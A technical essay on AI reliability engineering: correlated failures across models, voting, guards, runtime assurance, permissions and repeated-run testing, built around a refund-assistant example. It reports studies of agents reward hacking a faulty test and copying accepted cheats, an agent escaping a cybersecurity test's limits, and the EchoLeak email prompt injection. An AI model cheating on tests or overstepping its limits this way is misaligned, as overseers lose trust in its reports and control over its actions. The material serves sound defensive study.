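Redundancy is the classic way to build a reliable system from less reliable parts. An aircraft might carry three computers and act on any output that at least two of them agree on. If this worked equally well for AI, it would also make testing easier, because a developer could show that each model has a modest failure rate and then calculate a much lower rate for the group. That calculation depends on how often the models fail on the same requests.

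### The arithmetic of two-out-of-three voting

Suppose three versions of a system each fail with probability p, and a voter follows the majority. The vote goes wrong if exactly two versions fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. Together that makes

3p² − 2p³.

If three programs fail independently, each on 1% of inputs, a majority vote among them fails on about 0.03%, so voting makes failures more than 30 times rarer. If each program fails only once in a million inputs, Butler and Finelli calculate that the vote would fail about three times in 10¹² inputs.

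These figures assume that the versions fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several redundant parts fail at once for the same reason. Three computers might share a power supply, and three refund assistants might share an ambiguous policy clause or a wrong date in the order database. If a tenth of each version's failures are common to all three, then at p = 1% the shared failures affect 0.1% of requests, and voting can't remove them. Voting reduces the remaining, independent failures to about 0.02%, so the total is about 0.12%, four times the figure for independent versions.

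Shared failures matter more as the versions improve. At p = 0.1%, independent versions would give a failure rate of 0.0003%, but if all versions share a tenth of their failures, those alone contribute 0.01%, more than 30 times as much. Voting can then reduce the failure rate at most tenfold, however many versions vote.

### Programs written by separate teams

Hardware engineers can reasonably expect redundant parts to fail independently when the parts are in separate boxes with separate power supplies. Software engineers hoped to get the same independence by having separate teams write a program from one specification. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. At that failure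 rate, independent versions should have produced at most about 170 pairs of simultaneous failures, but the actual number was much higher. Later experiments by other researchers also found more simultaneous failures than independence would predict.

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, if 2% of refund requests are hard, and each of three models gets a random half of the hard ones wrong and all the others right, each model fails on 1% of requests. At least two of the three models fail on half of the hard requests, so the majority vote is also wrong on 1% of all requests. Voting therefore doesn't lower the failure rate, even if the models share no code or training data.

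Researchers disagreed about how credible the multi-version experiments were. One reasonable objection is that a program that fails on one input in 1,400 is far less reliable than flight software, and better programs might share fewer failures. Butler and Finelli did not take sides, but pointed out that all such experiments can observe shared failures only in systems unreliable enough to have some. Researchers can therefore refute independence for unreliable systems, but they can never confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

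In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, a two-out-of-three system would fail about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. But if joint failures actually happened at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a test lasting 100 years would probably reveal none, and developers who took this as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability more than 300-fold. Butler and Finelli also saw no way to avoid measuring joint failures directly. The vote can fail if any two versions fail together, so a system that fails less than once in a billion hours needs pairs that fail together less often than that. Showing this takes about as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable enough.

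The targets for most AI applications are much less strict. If a refund assistant fails on 1% of requests, its developers can collect enough failures to measure how often a second model fails on the same requests.

### Different language models choose the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in more than 350 models. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The HuggingFace collection covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the Helm collection covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

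| Collection | Agreement if models picked wrong answers at random | Actual average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 13% | 42% |
| Helm | 33% | 60% |

Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. Whatever the reason, in a voting system two models that agree on a wrong answer outvote a third that is right.

When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture, but this was also true of accurate models from different companies. A designer who picks the three best models on the market may therefore get less variety than expected, even if each comes from a different company. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew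 of no published connection between them.

They also used some models to grade others. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

In a further experiment, the models screened job applicants. Each simulated employer picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the 20 employers had decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. The actual figure was around 20%. Every employer was filling the same job, so some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for it, but a good applicant whom one model underrates is also less likely to get an interview elsewhere.

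### Two agents on the same missions

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) directly measured how often two models are wrong at the same time, which agreement between their wrong answers does not show. It used 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying refund policies and checking transaction limits, and ordinary code scored the results. In each task, one agent handed its work to a second. The first always ran on Mistral Small, a fairly small language model. The second ran on the same model, a weaker model from the same company, or a model from Google. Each pairing had 6,000 tasks.

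| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 36% | 90% | 784 |
| Weaker model, same company | 39% | 51% | 38% | 74% | 131 |
| Model from another company | 38% | 37% | 33% | 79% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that the second fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the agents failed independently.

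If the two copies of Mistral Small had failed independently, both would have failed on about 15% of missions. Both actually failed on 36%, so a second copy was almost useless as a backup. For a task that needs both agents to succeed, multiplying their success rates predicts success on 38% of missions, but the pair succeeded on 60% because their failures fell on the same missions. Multiplication therefore overestimates reliability when one agent backs up the other and underestimates it when both must succeed. Pan and colleagues cite these results as a reason not to multiply the reliabilities of components.

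Changing the model reduced the association, though both agents still failed on most of the missions where either did. Bhardwaj and colleagues had also predicted that using a model from a different company would reduce it further, but this made no consistent difference. The weaker model from the same company failed alone on 757 missions, which makes its overlap smaller than that of Google's model without making its other failures any more independent. The odds ratio is less affected by such differences in failure rates.

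In a handoff, the first agent's mistakes can also cause the second's. But the association was similarly strong in two other arrangements, where the agents worked without seeing each other's output. A more serious limitation is that the models failed on more than a third of missions, so many shared failures may reflect missions that were too hard for any small model. When the stronger Grok 4.5 was the first agent, it failed on 1.7% of missions and the second agent failed on 5.9%. Both failed on 29% of the missions where either did, but the second agent still failed on all 33 missions that Grok failed.

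Few similar figures exist for systems in everyday use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model or tools may fail together, but says the evidence from deployed systems is limited.

### Why voting worked on a million-step puzzle

In the million-step Towers of Hanoi solution by Meyerson and colleagues, all the votes came from the same small model, yet they corrected every error. This worked because nearly all the errors were random. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong in both runs.

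The success of the full run is stronger evidence. The model erred on about one step in 1,000. If 1% of those errors had been shared by every vote, about ten wrong moves would have survived the voting in a million steps. None did, so by the zero-failure bound, at most about 0.3% of errors were shared in this way, with 95% confidence.

Several features of the task kept shared errors rare. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position, so the right answer was nearly always much more likely than any wrong one. If a wrong answer had been more likely than the right one at some step, more votes would have made the mistake more certain. Answers were also short enough for the program to check whether they matched exactly. When one call covers many steps, two answers rarely match in full, and Meyerson and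 colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

They also discarded suspicious answers, meaning those longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or in the wrong format. They limited length because the error rate rose from about 0.1% to about 10% once an answer exceeded roughly 700 tokens. When they tried repairing badly formatted answers, the first two votes were wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain. Even with these precautions, a few steps were unusually error-prone, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

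Some of a refund assistant's work resembles these steps, such as copying the purchase date from an order and checking whether it is within 30 days. Deciding whether "unused" covers a jacket that someone tried on outdoors is different, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in other long tasks, agents' reliability falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. It concludes that errors at different steps are positively correlated. This is doubtful, because if errors cluster in the same runs, more runs should finish without any, just as the two copies of Mistral Small succeeded together more often than multiplying their success rates would predict. A likelier explanation is that the error rate rises during a task, as it did in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

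### Chains of agents that add no information

Many AI applications pass a case from a planner to a worker and then to a reviewer, all of them language models reading the same documents. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) proved in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that such a chain cannot make better decisions on average than one ideal decision maker with the same documents, unless some agent receives new information from outside.

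In the proof, each agent's message depends only on the documents, earlier messages and chance, so the final decision is a function of the documents, possibly with random variation. For any set of documents, an ideal decision maker chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, and a chain can at best choose the same one.

Passing messages can also lose information. Suppose that, given the full record, a refund is 90% likely to be owed in half of all cases and 10% likely in the other half, depending on the return date. If the planner's summary leaves out the date, the reviewer's best forecast is 50% for every case. Ao and colleagues show that under the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its error, such a summary raises the average penalty by the average squared change in the forecast. Here that is 0.4², or 0.16.

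The theorem compares chains with an ideal decision maker, and real language models fall well short of one. An ideal player would never make a wrong move in the Towers of Hanoi, but a real model does, which is why voting helped. A reviewer can similarly catch a slip in the worker's reasoning. But it can't find out that a parcel never arrived if none of the documents mention it. For that, the chain needs a new source, such as the courier's tracking database.

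### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Agents can also fail together because they see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They could report the problem, submit honest code that failed the test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Their instructions forbade cheating.

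Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If three agents work separately and each cheats 7% of the time, a majority cheats in about 1.4% of cases, and at least one cheats in about 20%. If the other two agents then see the accepted cheat and revise their work, a majority cheats in nearly all of that 20%.

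An AI reviewer gave only partial protection. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the system had accepted the cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

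Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, planted the first cheat and covered only one kind of programming problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The 94% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often agents cheat in practice. But the experiments show that tests of single agents can miss a large source of shared failures.

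### When to use voting, different models or an AI checker

Voting among copies of one model is worthwhile for small steps when a program can compare the answers, the model is usually right, and its mistakes vary from run to run. A developer can easily check whether the mistakes vary by running the model ten times on each request it got wrong.

Different models can correct some mistakes that copies of one model would repeat. It makes sense to choose them by how much their measured failures overlap, because models from different companies may still fail together. Adding a model only for variety is risky, as in the Bhardwaj experiment, where the weaker model added many failures of its own.

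For decisions such as refunds, two models may be enough if staff handle their disagreements. Suppose each model is wrong on 1% of requests and a tenth of those failures are shared. Both then make the same wrong decision on about 0.11% of requests, which is slightly lower than the error rate of a vote among three such models. The two models disagree on about 1.8% of requests, so a shop with 10,000 requests a month would have to review about 180. Paying staff to review them is probably a better use of money than adding a third model.

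An AI checker is most useful when it has information or tools that the first model lacked. For example, it might look up a parcel's tracking record or run the code the first model wrote. If it only rereads the same conversation, the developer should measure how many of the first model's real mistakes it catches. Planted mistakes are a poor substitute because they may be easier to catch than the mistakes the two models share. A checker made of ordinary code is less likely to share a language model's mistakes, but it can only enforce rules someone has written down.

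### Measuring shared failures

To measure shared failures, a designer runs both models on the same representative requests and counts how often both fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, and neither fails. The most useful figure for a backup or checker is the share of the first model's failures that the second does not correct. In the experiment with two copies of Mistral Small, this share was 92% (2,177 of 2,366).

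The precision of this share depends on the number of failures observed, so a reliable model needs a long test. Under the zero-failure bound, testers can show that the second model shares at most a tenth of the first one's failures if they observe about 30 failures of the first model and the second handles all of those requests correctly. If the first model fails on 1% of requests, the test needs about 3,000 requests. Showing that the share is at most 1% would take about 30,000.

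Testing only hard requests produces failures faster, but it can make the models look independent when they aren't. In the example where each model got half of the hard requests wrong, the failures were independent among the hard requests but strongly associated across all requests. For designers who use such a test, the share of one model's failures that the other also had is a better measure than the odds ratio, because it was 50% in both cases.

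For larger groups, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) summarises the dependence as a single correlation ρ, which a designer can estimate from pairs of agents. If every pair has the same correlation, the average of n votes is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The two copies of Mistral Small had a correlation of 0.92. At that level two votes are worth 1.04 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.09. This is a simplification, because a group can contain failures that pairs do not reveal. Rabanser and colleagues list the measurement of a group's effective diversity among the open problems for AI agents.

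Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a more cautious method for tasks in which every agent has to succeed. They count how often each pair or trio of agents succeeds together, then calculate the lowest success rate for the whole group that is compatible with those counts. Four agents running the same model all succeeded on 53% of 717 missions. With pairs alone, the method gave a lower bound of 25%, at 95% confidence, and adding trios raised this to 41%. As with other test evidence, a designer has to repeat the count after changing a model. If the agents will share a record of their work in use, they should also share it during the test, because Vaid's agents picked up most of their cheating from a shared record.

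## Failure analysis, guards and fallbacks in design

Engineers can assume that an AI model will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the application so that its mistakes do little harm. They start by listing what can go wrong, then choose controls to prevent, catch or limit each failure. They can't make an unreliable model safe just by adding more models, because a second model often repeats the first one's mistakes.

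### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers often draw up this list as a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways each part can fail, with the cause, effect, sign and control for each. Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by sorting failures into four levels:

- **Component:** the model, its data or a tool produces a wrong result or none at all.
- **Operating loop:** each output may look reasonable, but the agent skips a check, retries without limit or stops too late.
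- **Agent conduct:** the agent does something it had no authority to do.
- **Network and governance:** agents lose information as they pass work along, fail together, or work under weak oversight.

A single incident can involve all four levels. In one of their examples, an AI agent in a cybersecurity test finds an unintended route to the internet, continues past the limits of the test, and affects real systems. The incident also shows that the test had poor oversight. A control at any of the four levels might have stopped it.

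Part of an FMEA for the refund assistant could look like this:

| Failure and level | Cause | Effect | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies last year's 30-day limit (component) | Old policy among its documents | Pays refunds not owed | Refunds on orders past the current limit | Ordinary code compares the dates |
| Pays the same refund twice (operating loop) | The payment service pays, but its reply gets lost | The shop loses money | Two payments for one order | A unique number for each refund |
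| Pays into a new bank account (agent conduct) | Permissions too broad | A fraudster gets the money | Account differs from the original card | Refunds go only to the original card |
| Refuses a refund for a damaged item (network) | One agent's summary omits the damage | A customer loses out | Decisions differ when staff read the full record | Fixed fields and a link to the customer's message |
| Staff approve nearly every case (governance) | Too many cases to review | Errors get through | Staff approve planted errors | Fewer cases, with more time for each |

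The next task is to decide which failures matter most. Pan and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, but warn that a few of an agent's failures may be catastrophic while most are harmless. Suppose 29 of the assistant's 30 forbidden payouts in a month cost $30 each and one costs $1,830. That one payout accounts for two-thirds of the loss, so the assistant would look three times as safe in a month without it. A limit on refund size would probably help more than a small improvement in accuracy.

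An FMEA includes only failures that somebody has thought of, and it examines parts one at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that many serious accidents come from unexpected interactions among parts that all work as specified. They recommend also using methods that analyse the whole system and the people around it. Researchers applied one such method to an AI system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards.

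### Checking inputs and outputs

An input check rejects or corrects bad data before the application uses it. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269, 2021), which covers unmanned aircraft, requires checks that each value is possible, such as a compass heading between 0 and 360 degrees, and that the values are consistent with one another. The refund assistant could check that an order exists, that it belongs to the logged-in customer, and that the delivery date is not before the order date.

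Free text is much harder to check. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A crafted email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A filter can look for known tricks, but nobody can list every sentence that might mislead a language model.

Output checks are often stronger because the application can require a fixed format. The refund assistant might have to produce an order number, a reason from a short list, and an amount. Ordinary code would then look up the order and recalculate the amount. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it doesn't matter how an AI system produced a plan, schedule or program if a reliable conventional tool can verify the result.

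If an answer fails the check, the application can send the error message back to the model and ask it to try again. This often helps, but each retry also gives a bad answer another chance to pass. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers and the model produces five different bad answers, the chance that one gets through is about 5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest checking explanations of what would have changed a decision. For example, if the assistant refuses a refund but says it would have approved the request a week earlier, code can compare that claim with the deadline in the policy. But such explanations can be manipulated, so a valid one is weaker evidence than a recalculated amount.

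### Passing cases to a person

An assistant can abstain by passing a case to staff when its confidence falls below a threshold. The best threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. If an answer has a probability q of being wrong, an error costs L, a review costs r, and reviewers miss a share m of errors, a review is worthwhile when

q(1 − m)L > r.

Suppose a review costs $3 and reviewers catch every error. A $60 refund should go to staff if the assistant has more than a 5% chance of being wrong, and a $400 refund if the chance is above 0.75%. If reviewers miss 40% of errors, these thresholds rise to 8.3% and 1.25%, because each review prevents fewer errors. The confidence threshold should therefore depend on the size of the refund. The calculation also assumes that the assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which developers have to measure.

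Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. Bloomfield and Rushby say that people supervising automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. If 99 of every 100 recommendations are correct, a reviewer has little reason to look closely at the next one. The problem is worse when there are many cases to review. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is military AI that can identify 100 potential targets a day, compared with 50 a year for human analysts. Military doctrine requires people to approve the targets, but they can hardly examine so many properly.

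Even trained people with the right information can misjudge a situation. In 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of British Midland Flight 92, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots were used to earlier versions of the Boeing 737, in which cabin smoke suggested a fault in the right engine, so they shut that one down. Several instruments showed that the fault was on the left, but the pilots kept believing it was on the right. The left engine then failed and the plane crashed, killing 47 people.

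A reviewer who reads the assistant's recommendation before the order record may become attached to a wrong explanation in the same way, so showing the order and the policy first is probably better. The shop can also estimate m by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the staff approve.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

A refund can wait for a member of staff, but a car or drone may need a safe action within a fraction of a second. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, provides one. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

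1. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system.
2. A simple safe controller can stop the system or keep it stable.
3. A monitor watches the system and switches to the safe controller when there is danger.

The monitor and the safe controller form a guard, a separate, usually simpler component that blocks or replaces unsafe outputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller does not need to match the AI's abilities. A car's safe controller might only be able to brake.

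The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. If a car travels at speed v, its brakes take time t to respond, and they then slow it at a rate a, the car needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with a half-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, this is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. A monitor that can reliably detect obstacles only within 50 metres therefore limits the car to that speed, however well the AI can see.

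Nesti and colleagues also separate the AI from the safety software, although both run on the same chip. This protects the monitor if an attacker takes control of the AI's operating system, and lets the safe controller take over if the neural network produces its output too late. In tests on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, the fallback prevented failures that the AI would have caused.

F3269 turns this design into requirements for "runtime assurance" (checks and corrections while the system operates). The designer sets limits that the aircraft must never cross, and a lower threshold at which the monitor switches to a recovery function. The guard covers only conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and the recovery function can correct it. For example, if the monitor detects low altitude at any speed but the recovery climb works only above 40 knots, the guard does not protect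 the aircraft below 40 knots, and the standard does not allow the designer to rely on it there.

The standard also requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. It recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing rapid switching between the AI and its fallback. A developer could update the untrusted AI after certification with less new approval work, because the safety argument depends on the guard.

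F3269 gives the example of a system already used on US Air Force F-16 fighters, in which the pilot is the untrusted component. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious, an autopilot takes over, steers away from the ground and returns control to the pilot.

### How much a guard helped in simulation

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of a guard in a driving simulator. They made an AI driver fail to detect a stationary obstacle, either in its own lane or in the next one, where it posed no danger. The guard used lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and conventional software that provably detects obstacles of a given height within a certain distance. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

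| Design | Crashes with obstacle ahead | Routes finished with obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 10 |
| AI with plain guard | 0 | 1 |
| AI with guard that uses AI lane data | 0 | 7 |

The plain guard prevented every crash but also stopped the car for obstacles that posed no danger. With lane data from the AI, the guard could ease off the accelerator instead of braking hard. In a separate simulator, Bansal and colleagues had the guard send information about the obstacle to the AI planner, which found a safe way past in 29 of 39 runs.

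Ten runs without a crash show only that the crash rate in this situation is below about 26%, at 95% confidence. A mathematical proof that the guard will stop the car in time is stronger evidence, but it assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so it does not cover a child running into the road.

The use of lane data is also somewhat suspect. Bansal and colleagues prove that using it preserves the guarantee if obstacle detection is the only AI function that fails. But in their experiment the same neural network detected lanes and obstacles from the same sensors, so low sun might disrupt both. If the network then placed the car's own lane too far to the left, the guard might give low priority to an obstacle straight ahead. They acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover this case, for which their formulas give a higher risk than with the plain guard.

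### Permissions and reversible actions

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted program. The shop could let the assistant read only the logged-in customer's orders and refund only the original card, up to $200 per refund and $3,000 a day in total. If an impostor talked the assistant into a refund, the money would then go to the real customer.

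With these limits, the shop knows that wrong payouts can't exceed $3,000 a day, even if it doesn't know how often the model fails. The payment system has to enforce the limits, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. If one agent delegates to another, the payment system should also check the customer's original authorisation, since a summary of it may be wrong.

Limits on single actions don't stop a harmful series of permitted ones, such as 15 refunds of $199 to the same customer. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend combining fixed rules with a monitor that checks for suspicious sequences. The response should depend on the severity of the risk and can range from extra logging to pausing the agent, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action or isolating the system.

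Reversible actions give people time to find mistakes. For example, the assistant could record each refund immediately while the payment system waited 24 hours before sending the money. If a daily check found 15 of the 30 forbidden payouts, staff could cancel those 15 at no loss, although honest customers would wait a day longer. Restoring an earlier state, called rollback, works best when the application logs each action separately, because restoring yesterday's whole database would also erase today's valid orders. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so they need stricter checks beforehand.

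### Retries, timeouts and circuit breakers

Many failures start in the tools around the model. If an order database randomly fails to answer 5% of calls, allowing three attempts reduces the failure rate to about 1 in 8,000 (0.05³). During an outage, however, all three attempts fail, and the extra calls can slow recovery. Retries can also multiply. If the agent, its tool software and the database connection each make up to three attempts, a single request can produce 27 calls.

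A timeout stops the application from waiting forever, but it does not show whether the action took place. If the payment service pays a refund and its reply gets lost, a simple retry pays the customer twice. To prevent this, the application can give each refund a unique number, and the payment service can ignore any request with the number of a refund it has already paid.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a tool that keeps failing. After five failures in a row, it might block all calls for a minute, then let one through as a test and resume normal service if that call succeeds. A circuit breaker can also protect the shop from its own assistant. If refunds in one hour reach three times their usual value, it could suspend payouts and send new cases to staff. This would catch a faulty policy update that caused hundreds of wrong refunds, even if each refund looked normal on its own. The breaker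 might also stop valid refunds in the January rush, so the shop should adjust the threshold for the season.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's argument for guards

Most of these controls limit what the model can do without making the model itself better. Bloomfield and Rushby provide a general argument for this approach in their report, which they revised in 2025. A shorter statement followed from Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. The argument has four steps:

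1. A critical system needs a very low failure rate, and testing alone cannot establish one.
2. Engineers therefore also need to understand how the critical parts work, how they fail, and why they have the required safety properties.
3. Nobody understands AI components well enough for this, because training produces their behaviour and their inner workings are opaque.
4. Designers should therefore treat AI components as untrusted and base safety on guards, preferably conventional ones that engineers can understand thoroughly.

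They summarise this as seeking the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

The first step is well supported for aircraft and cars but matters less for many everyday applications. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing may be enough where failures are less serious. The third step could weaken as researchers learn more about neural networks. The report mentions progress in linking concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but describes this as far short of the understanding that safety assurance requires.

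The final step is most convincing when a guard can detect the danger without AI. For example, a conventional navigation system can detect when a drone is about to leave its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by running a driverless shuttle on its own track so that it does not need AI to recognise cyclists.

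### Where guards fall short

A guard needs accurate information about its surroundings, and in a car that information often comes from AI. If the AI misses a pedestrian, a guard that checks the planned route against the AI's map of the road will approve a route that hits the pedestrian. In the 2018 Uber crash, the software kept changing its classification of the woman the car hit between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so a guard with the same information could not have predicted her path.

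A guard with its own simple sensor avoids this problem but can do less. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses automatic emergency braking, which can use radar and conventional software. Such a system may brake unnecessarily or too hard, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report cites American Automobile Association tests in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

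One recommended design has several layers of protection, as in nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third can shut it down. Suppose a car's main AI detects a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. An emergency brake would later treat the box as an obstacle and stop the car abruptly. A second AI, designed only for safety, could change lanes before that happens. This second AI doesn't have to be reliable enough to guarantee safety, because its purpose is to make emergency braking rare.

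Attackers can also deceive a guard. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) cites a method for calculating the risk of failure from a monitor's delays and its measured rates of missed dangers and false alarms. The method works for random errors, but an attacker can choose when and how the monitor errs. For example, a rule that automatically refunds lost parcels offers little protection if a fraudster can alter the tracking record.

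False alarms can do harm as well. Let p be the probability that the AI makes a dangerous error, m the share of these errors that the guard misses, f the false alarm rate, and h the probability that a false alarm causes harm. The total probability of harm is about

pm + (1 − p)fh.

Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 decisions and the guard misses 1% of these errors. Missed errors then cause harm once in a million decisions. If the guard also raises a false alarm once in 1,000 decisions, and 1% of false alarms cause an accident, false alarms cause harm ten times in a million decisions. The guard still makes the system about nine times safer, but its designers would gain more by reducing false alarms than by catching more errors.

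Even harmless false alarms make a service less available. Suppose a guard on the refund assistant catches 27 of the 30 forbidden payouts in 10,000 requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the other requests. It would block about 199 legitimate requests, so only about one alarm in eight would be genuine. Staff who review the blocked requests may soon start approving them without looking.

Open-ended tasks are harder still. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) admit that correctness is difficult to specify or check when a language model can do almost anything a person does at a computer. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes that AI agents try to make to cloud computing systems. Fixed rules control how a change gets approved, but the judgment of whether it makes sense is still probabilistic. A guard may also approve a series of safe steps that never completes the task. *Mission-Level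 Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that guards for driverless cars mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether the car can still complete its trip.

Many open-ended tasks also have no simple safe output. A car can usually stop, but a medical assistant that refuses to say whether a child's symptoms need urgent treatment might delay care.

### The case for a more dependable model

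These problems support the opposing view that developers must make the model itself dependable, through better training, testing and internal safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "trustworthiness" perspective and accept that many systems need some of each approach.

One good reason to improve the model is that the more often it fails, the more reliable its guard has to be. The boiler's AI controller needed a much more reliable shut-off because it lost control more often, and F3269 tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for poor design. Another reason is that a guard can block a wrong answer but usually can't supply the right one, so an application that blocks half its answers may be safe but isn't reliable.

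Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that improving the model can remove its most serious failures. They borrow an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who compares two systems that each fail once in a million uses. The first has 100 faults, each causing one failure per 100 million uses, while the second has 100,000 faults, each causing one failure per 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, developers will have seen nearly all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. If language models resemble the second system, fixing failures as they appear will hardly improve them. Internal safeguards are also weak because they rely on the same understanding of the situation as the model they are meant to check.

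The case for external limits is strong, especially for limits on effects. A $200 cap on refunds works whether the model misapplied the policy, accepted a fraudulent claim or failed in a way nobody has imagined. But Bloomfield and Rushby go too far when they call aligning opaque AI systems "an intractable problem". Developers can show that a model makes fewer than one wrong refund in 1,000 without fully explaining how it works, provided the test requests resemble real ones.

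In the refund assistant, ordinary code should control who can get a refund, how much they get, and which card it goes to. The model has to judge whether a jacket that someone tried on outdoors counts as unused, because no simple rule can decide that. Only a better model or a careful reviewer will reduce mistakes in those judgements.

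## Controlled tests of AI agents with repeated runs and injected faults

Testers can measure how dependable a model's judgement is by giving an agent the same task several times, rewording the request, or making one of its tools fail. These experiments show what an average success rate does not, such as whether the agent fails on the same cases every time.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two refund assistants take a test of ten cases, and each succeeds on 80% of its attempts. The first always handles the same eight cases correctly, while the second has an 80% chance of handling each case correctly. As with the two airline agents, pass^k distinguishes them. Averaged across the ten cases, the chance of five successes in five attempts is 80% for the first assistant and 0.8⁵, or 33%, for the second.

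Outcome consistency also separates the two assistants, but it treats repeated failure as just as consistent as repeated success. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and its overall score is the average across tasks. A task that the agent always or never solves scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. The first assistant therefore has a consistency of 1, and the second has (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

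Any agent that averages 80% must fall between these extremes, with a pass^5 between 33% and 80% and a consistency between 0.36 and 1.

A test with few runs overstates consistency. With K runs per task, the measured score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2. The second assistant would score about 0.49.

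### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measure twelve properties of agents in four groups.

| Dimension | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, and cost |
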